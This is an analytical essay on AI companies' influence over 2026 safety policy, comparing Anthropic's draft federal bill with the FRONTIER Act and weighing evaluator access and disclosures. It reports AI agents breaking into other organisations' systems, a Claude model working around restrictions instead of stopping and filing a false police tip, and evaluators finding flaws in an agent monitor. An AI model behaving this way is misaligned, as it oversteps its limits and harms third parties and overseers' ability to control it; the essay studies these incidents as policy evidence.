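None of the reported terms deals with discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, job losses or harm to children. The companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 had at least included watermarks. The accord does address one present harm, hacking by AI agents, because agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. When reporters asked Trump the same day about another present concern, opposition to data centres, he said the companies would make "massive contributions to communities" and repeated his support for building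 the centres quickly.

The accord fits the distraction claim better than most of the earlier cases. Amodei's essay listed serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but none of his three steps was about jobs, and the accord that followed was almost entirely about controlling advanced systems. Still, there is no sign that anyone dropped proposed terms on discrimination or child safety to make room for terms on advanced systems, and a short voluntary document takes up very little legislative time.

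### Whether the executives led public opinion

Reuters and Ipsos polled Americans from 17 to 20 September, in the week after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times reports that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good.

The executives were probably following public opinion when they expressed general worry about AI. By 2025, polls had already shown widespread concern about losing control of it. The Reuters/Ipsos question about "serious harm" is also broad enough to cover parents who worry about their child talking to a chatbot but have never thought about runaway AI.

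It is harder to say who led on the slowdown itself. People answered the poll after several days of news about the industry's best-known figures calling for a slowdown, and some may have been repeating what they had heard. But the effect was probably modest, since headlines about extinction changed opinions only slightly in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Only a poll with the same wording from before 12 September could show how many people the executives persuaded.

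In the poll, 55 per cent of respondents favoured slowing down, but the accord contained no reported limit on speed. This gap is weak evidence of industry influence, because three of the industry's most prominent executives had also publicly asked for a slowdown, and the president had his own reasons for refusing. The poll also found that 73 per cent of respondents thought AI companies had done too little to prevent harm, and these people are unlikely to be satisfied by an agreement under which those companies supervise themselves.

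### The dispute over sincerity

Many critics of the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed, thought its signatories were exaggerating the danger, but some of the harshest criticism of him in 2026 came from people who believed his warnings. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, released a new one on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The new statement's organisers also pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

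In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) likewise thought Amodei had not gone far enough. She noted his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

Other critics focused on what the companies stood to gain. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It was overtaking OpenAI, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. If every company slowed to the same rate, the leader would stay ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption could let competitors agree on safety tests, but also on matters that have more to do with profits. This suspicion is less convincing in Altman's case, because he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

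The companies' main defence is that one firm stopping alone would not help, because the others would carry on. Amodei adds that refusing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian governments. He also believes that a leading company can improve the behaviour of the rest, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

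Amodei weakens this defence when he concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that slowed down alone would put less pressure on its rivals, which should help at least a little. It might not help much. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could soon reach the point where Anthropic had stopped. The defence is therefore a better argument against a permanent halt by one company than against a shorter delay.

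Mowshowitz makes the related objection that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to copy its safety practices, but its speed also encourages them to hurry towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because Anthropic's practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example without being in the lead, though he thinks the example is then less effective.

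### How to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one

A call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of an executive's motives, because a company that cared only about profit might also make it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also means they give up little by supporting it.

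Some invented numbers show why cost matters. Suppose that a sincere executive in Amodei's position would call for a joint slowdown 90 per cent of the time, and a purely strategic one 60 per cent of the time. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability that he is sincere only to 60 per cent:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

Suppose 40 per cent of sincere executives would accept an expensive delay without waiting for competitors, but only 10 per cent of strategic ones would. Seeing an executive accept such a delay would then raise the probability that the executive is sincere from 50 to 80 per cent, even though most sincere executives would not accept it.

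Anthropic says it has accepted such a delay. Amodei revealed on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, Amodei said the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

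This is better evidence than the September essay, but it isn't conclusive. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a purely commercial company might have spent some of that time the same way. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, while many people were accusing the company of hypocrisy. Outsiders also cannot easily tell when training would otherwise have begun. The embedded evaluators could check that if Anthropic gave them the planning documents and let them publish their findings.

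Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains each model that "advances the frontier". During that time it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. If it trained such a model every four months, the wait would take up about 12 per cent of the interval. The restriction is real but small, and the company calls it experimental.

Positions on legislation can be revealing too, especially when they would cost the company money. Amodei had preferred a single federal standard in October 2025, but by November 2026 he wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any law that would shield companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. A company trying to use safety rules to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.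 His essay is a public statement, though, and Anthropic's private lobbying on the draft federal bill it published in October would be better evidence.

The clearest commitment would name the circumstances in which a company would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only Anthropic can judge whether it believes this. Tying the promise to a specific test result that outside evaluators could confirm would make it much easier to check, and harder for the company to reinterpret when a competitor was about to overtake it. Anthropic's decision to drop its earlier pause commitments counts against it for this reason, even if it is right that pausing alone achieves little.

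OpenAI's record is also mixed. It said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. Postponing a share sale can be very expensive, although companies often have several reasons for doing so. But OpenAI had been slow to disclose some of its agents' misbehaviour. There is less evidence about Musk, who supported a slowdown and whose company signed the accord, but who made no known commitment to delay a model.

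Amodei's warning may be sincere even if his company would benefit from the policies in his essay. Karpf is willing to assume that the concern is genuine, but still objects to letting Amodei decide how fast the industry should go.

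## Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, while Amodei was publicly urging AI companies to slow down, Anthropic showed a confidential draft of a federal safety bill to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. In most of the earlier cases, companies tried to change what lawmakers had written, but Anthropic wrote this legal text itself, which makes its request unusually easy to compare with the alternatives.

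The draft put into legal language the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic had published in June. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would require developers to test frontier models, publish summaries of the results, hire at least one independent evaluator and protect their model weights. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company was trying to shape a debate that was moving fast and largely without its involvement.

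### How Commerce could block a model

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how the draft would work:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and check a company's models. The company may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk reports it to Commerce within 72 hours.
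3. If Commerce wants to block the model, it petitions a federal court and makes the case itself.
4. The court decides. No other agency or official may suspend the model.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the 72 hours start when the evaluator finishes the assessment. If so, an evaluator who noticed a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment would not have to tell Commerce about it for almost two months.

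The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models. These include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would not preempt child-safety or civil-rights laws, so a state could still protect children from companion chatbots.

### A harm below the threshold

A court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic took the figures from California law.

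Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model would help criminals shut down the computers of a regional hospital group, probably within days of its release. The evaluator expects 40 deaths and $700 million in damage. The risk is foreseeable and imminent, and a cyberattack is one of the three listed causes, but neither figure is high enough for Commerce to have grounds to ask a court to block the model.

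The victims' families could still sue afterwards. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in defence of the draft that it preserves state common law on liability (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The prospect of a lawsuit might persuade a company to hold the model back, but the company would make that decision.

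### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. They wanted one national standard instead of differing state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

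The table compares the *FRONTIER Act* with Anthropic's draft. Details of the Act come from the bill itself (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and details of the draft come from *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Stanciuc, TechSpot and Hashim, 2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce; no licence or federal standards | Need a licence from Commerce, which can revoke it |
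| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours after completing the assessment | 72 hours after concluding that the risk exists |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| How a court judges the case | Decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators | May overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful |
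| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Causes | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from the developer's control | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; escape from control |
| Other federal bodies | May not suspend a model | May not restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk; this includes the President |
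| State laws it preempts | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; suspension of a model because of catastrophic risk | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce sets minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and reviews them every year |

Since the two texts use the same figures, Commerce could not use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power against the hospital model either. But the Act restricts other agencies only when they act because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an agency with some other legal power over the hospital model could still use that power. TechSpot describes the restriction in Anthropic's draft more broadly, though Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers.

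The biggest difference is that Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to win in court before it can stop anything, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. Once it receives the order, it can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The order lapses within 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a fresh finding for each renewal. The company can challenge only a final order in court, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional.

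The FRONTIER Act has its own weaknesses. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire a licensed evaluator. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned $1 billion would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, but no licensed evaluator would judge whether that framework was good enough. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Licensed evaluators would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, so losing their licence would be the main penalty for careless work. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation sums up its verdict in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

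### Objections to the evaluators

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators without licences would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A company in a hurry has good reason to choose an evaluator that wants two weeks and a summary over one that wants three months and access to internal records. Companies would also choose their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce would first have to approve the evaluator's methods and confirm its independence from the industry.

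Cimino replied that Anthropic wants states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That role would help only if states used it, and the October draft preempted state laws on outside evaluation.

### Objections to the court's role

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would require the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. Commerce would presumably describe that danger in its petition, but a law that lists only the harms of blocking encourages judges to give them more weight.

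Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the proposal to the emergency powers officials have over dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and accepted that the standard of proof must not be "so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

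Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on its Fable model. According to LawAI, these amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after its treatment by what he calls a "capricious executive branch".

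The FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry with time limits and hearings, but a company could still face a damaging interruption. Even if it asked for a hearing immediately, it could wait about a month before it could challenge the order in court. Amodei himself considers six weeks a long delay, so Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead even if the order was mistaken. Going to court first protects the company from both political pressure and commercial loss, and the text alone cannot show which mattered more to whoever wrote it.

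### Preemption and later rules

Calvin also objected that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He concluded that the bill probably makes dangerous models harder to block than existing law does. This is the most serious criticism, because a safety bill should at least preserve the protection people already have. The FRONTIER Act preempts fewer state powers and does not cover suspensions.

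Anthropic conceded most on preemption. Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. He said preemption should be narrow and that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He also said the new wording would make it clearer that states keep a role in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. Mowshowitz welcomed the concession but still found the position unacceptable because he did not consider the draft a very strong standard.

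Hashim criticised the draft as rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never write standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and states could not fill most of the gap, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. He found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027. His objection is persuasive even to someone who doubts Clark's forecast, because nobody can list in 2026 everything an evaluator should test for in 2030.

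The size of the threshold also drew criticism. Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz thinks incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face have strengthened the case for lower thresholds, because campaigners can now point to real events instead of a hypothetical disaster.

Hashim credited the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: security inside AI companies, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. A frontier company has inside knowledge of all three, so its advice was most likely to be useful there. Congress could add those provisions to the FRONTIER Act without accepting the rest of Anthropic's text.

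### What happened to the two bills

On 7 December, Amodei answered further criticism from Bullock in a long post on X. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that it was not a formal bill and that he had not read it himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) adds that he took responsibility for two mistakes, which were that his team had packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He said that if he had seriously been trying to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

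This does not fit well with what Anthropic said in October, when a spokesperson called the text "this bill" and said it represented the framework's proposals, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. TechSpot quotes the company as saying the text contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The text could also influence a law without Amodei's full attention, because a busy congressional aide can copy a clause he never read.

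Amodei also said in the post that he personally wrote several alternative structures for California's SB 1047, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. After SB 53 became law, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He believes the company also played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which Anthropic's federal draft would have preempted.

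Amodei promised that Anthropic would support laws based on his November essay, with mandatory tests and audits and the power to delay or block a dangerous release. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that the company will back bills that fit these principles and try to amend those that do not. Anthropic does not appear to have released the new preemption clause, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced its draft.

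The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in one of them, Energy and Commerce. According to Stanciuc, it was still before Congress in late October. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Amodei's own proposals may not fare better. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported on 1 December that they had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

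### Whether this was capture

Anthropic's attempt to influence Congress is better documented than most, since the text is public and the chief executive has admitted that his staff wrote it. Capture also requires a policy outcome against the public interest, which remains unproven because Congress has not adopted the draft.

Anthropic's bill and the FRONTIER Act both use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, give evaluators 72 hours to report, and preempt many of the same state laws. These similarities do not show that Anthropic shaped the Act. Anthropic began promoting its framework in June, but Obernolte and Trahan also circulated a discussion draft that month. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the Act would preempt, so the Act's drafters knew the California law from which Anthropic took its threshold.

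If Congress later passed the FRONTIER Act without licences for evaluators, or required Commerce to win in court before blocking a model, critics could point to an outcome. They would still have to show that the change left the public less protected and that Anthropic caused it, rather than other companies or lawmakers who already distrusted the Commerce Department. The best evidence would be successive versions of the bill and emails between congressional staff and Anthropic.

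## What companies know and whether it entitles them to a role

Anthropic's draft bill was strongest on subjects that few people outside a frontier company have seen firsthand, such as models that escape containment. Defenders of a large role for company leaders have this kind of contribution in mind. But the draft's procedure for blocking models would also have protected Anthropic, and a company's understanding of containment doesn't necessarily make it right about who should have the power to stop it.

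### The argument from expertise

The argument for giving companies a role starts from what only they can observe. Their staff use a new model before the public does, and some models never go on sale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders are still studying the previous generation. Staff also read the logs when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, and they know the drawbacks of safeguards. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also turn away some medical students, and only the company has the records needed to count them.

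Officials without this knowledge may write rules that don't work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of thresholds that lawmakers designed before reasoning models existed. These models gain much of their ability in a later stage of training, so many of the thresholds missed models that were plainly at the frontier. Ball also lists tasks that only a developer can take the main responsibility for, such as checking training data for hidden vulnerabilities and watching for illegal requests. If a law demands something impossible in these areas, companies will either ignore it or withdraw useful products.

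Governments also struggle to hire people who could fill the gap, because companies pay much more. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Von Knebel from the Canadian research institute Mila, says that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is concentrated almost entirely in the companies that governments want to regulate. Von Knebel accepts that regulators need this expertise, but warns that public accountability suffers if companies alone decide what regulators should know.

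All this is a better argument for listening to a company's engineers than to its chief executive. Amodei says he had not read his company's draft bill. An official who wants to know how often a safeguard fails should ask the person who maintains it.

### The right to be heard

Companies can also claim a hearing because a rule will bind them. People in that position should be able to explain how the rule would affect them, whether or not they have expertise, just as a court hears a defendant who knows nothing about law. This principle supports the hearing in the FRONTIER Act, where a company can contest an order to withdraw its model.

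Other people affected by AI rules have the same right to be heard. Rules on hiring software affect the job applicants it rejects as much as they affect its maker, and rules on AI agents affect a hospital whose network an agent might attack as much as they affect the agent's developer. The right to be heard therefore doesn't justify special access for frontier companies, such as the workshops on Europe's Code of Practice that most other participants could not attend.

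### Informing, drafting and deciding

A company can take part in making a rule by informing officials, helping draft the text, or deciding what the rule will be. The two arguments support these roles to different degrees.

| Role | Argument from expertise | Right to be heard |
|---|---|---|
| Informing officials of test results, incidents and costs | Strong support, even for making it compulsory | Supports a chance to describe costs and object |
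| Drafting legal text | Supports technical comments on a draft | Supports comments on the same terms as everyone else affected |
| Deciding how much risk the public must accept | Little support | No support for deciding alone |

Officials' need for a company's facts is a reason to make it disclose them, as California's expert group concluded in 2025.

It is harder to judge whether companies should help draft rules. Anthropic's practical advice improved SB 1047, but whoever writes the text can also settle questions that are not technical. Von Knebel describes a European Union expert group on AI ethics that had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group's guidelines won praise around the world, but they left out proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens because industry representatives wanted a "positive vision".

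An engineer may be able to estimate that a safeguard would halve the risk of a serious cyberattack and delay a product by two months. But as with Europe's technical standards on discrimination, engineering expertise can't determine whether the public should accept the higher risk to get the product sooner.

If a company is officials' only source of information, it can go from informing their decisions to making them. Von Knebel calls this information capture. A company may overwhelm officials with complex material, or show them only the evidence that suits it, and officials who cannot check what it tells them will tend to reach the conclusion it prefers.

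### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that provides some of the best support for the argument from expertise. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government promptly, before they told the public, and restricted access to the findings. They also moved up their own switch to newer, unaffected encryption standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

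Officials would have been very unlikely to learn this from a hearing with professors. The warning also gave other organisations time to change their encryption before an attacker made the same discovery.

Besides informing the government, the companies consulted closely with officials about what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) complains that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a separate notice that day, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and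 widespread threat. Both statements can be true, since a threat may be serious without being immediate, but outsiders cannot judge because nobody has named the affected algorithms. Secrecy is easy to defend here because publishing the methods would help attackers first.

The companies' record on their own agents is worse. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

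In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that in July one Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

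The companies had an interest in announcing the cryptographic weaknesses, because these were in other people's mathematics and finding them showed how capable the new models were. The agents' misbehaviour was embarrassing and could have led to lawsuits. A company that chose its disclosures to suit itself would produce this pattern. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an older example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

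Some of the delay may have a more innocent cause, because a company doesn't always know what its agents have done. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August only because they were collecting material that METR, an outside group, had asked for. They found a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic might otherwise have missed for much longer. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

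Public bodies can also observe such behaviour themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with its cyber safeguards switched off and published a report on 4 August about what went wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. Government laboratories can therefore make dangerous mistakes too, though the Institute did not need a company's permission to learn from its own.

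### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn with a company's cooperation. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, largely because of other evidence. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey was too small and the survey's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

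Three more reviews followed in the autumn. The first, dated 20 October, was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

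| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions | Risk of catastrophe was probably low |
| Speed of research, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |
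| Risks from automated research, 5 November | Private version of the risk report and other internal data | Could redact | Risk was low, but Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold |

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

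In the more thorough November assessment, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and talked to the researchers who had produced them. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject.

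METR's estimate that progress had doubled was very uncertain, and its staff would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers cannot weigh that uncertainty themselves because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions also protect the company's lead. METR was at least able to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

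Brinsa compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers would not have guessed how close the estimate was to 2. Five days after METR's November reviews, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

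METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic supplied free computing credits. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's newer terms go further. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving METR staff the "employee-like access" Amodei had promised. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six people would get nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The November redactions suggest that giving up the veto matters less if a company can still redact the evidence.

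### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

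The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A researcher might give an evaluator something important and still break a reasonable confidentiality rule. The three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what the rules allow may avoid saying even what is permitted.

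The evaluators did useful work at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. A company that can decide afterwards which conversations with an evaluator were acceptable has considerable control over what the evaluator learns. A law could reduce that control by specifying in advance what employees may tell an approved evaluator.

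### Why a biased expert is still worth hearing

Officials may still learn from a company that profits from weak rules. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows that an expert whose interests differ from the listener's can convey something useful, though not everything the expert knows.

Suppose the right strictness of a rule is a number *x* between 0 (no rule) and 1 (a ban), with every value equally likely. The company knows *x* and the regulator does not. The regulator wants to set the strictness at *x*, but the company would prefer *x* − 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

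The company cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed the company's reports, a company that knew the right answer was 0.6 would say 0.5. The regulator would start adding 0.1, the company would then say 0.4, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer statement can still be credible. Let the company say only whether *x* is below or above some cutoff *t*. If it says "below", the regulator's best choice is the middle of that range, *t*/2. If it says "above", the best choice is (1 + *t*)/2. For the company to be honest on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two outcomes when *x* is exactly *t*. The strictness it wants there, *t* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

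*t* − 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 0.25

*t* = 0.7

So the company can say "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the regulator sets 0.35 or 0.85 in response. When *x* is 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. For any lower *x* it prefers 0.35, and for any higher *x* it prefers 0.85, so it never gains by lying. A cutoff at 0.5 would fail because the company would sometimes gain by lying. The regulator would set 0.25 or 0.75, and if *x* were 0.55, the company would want 0.45. That is closer to 0.25, so the company would falsely say "below".

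The company cannot credibly divide the scale into three ranges either. With a bias of 0.1, each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one above it, and three such ranges do not fit between 0 and 1.

For a bias of *b*, the same steps give a cutoff of *t* = 0.5 + 2*b*, which reaches 1 when *b* is 0.25. At that bias or above, the company would say "below" whatever it knew, so its statement would convey nothing.

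A regulator who ignored the company would set 0.5 and have an average squared error of 0.083. With a bias of 0.1, listening to the company's crude message reduces that error by 63 per cent, to 0.031.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the company knows the right answer exactly, that the regulator knows the size and direction of the company's bias, and that the two deal with each other only once. They also assume that the company faces no direct penalty for what it says, that nobody can check its claims, and that the regulator cannot commit in advance to how it will respond. In AI policy, people disagree about the direction of the bias. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict, while the changes to SB 53 suggest that most of the industry wants weaker ones. Companies also deal with officials repeatedly, which gives them some reason to protect their reputation,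 and officials can compare one company's statements with another's.

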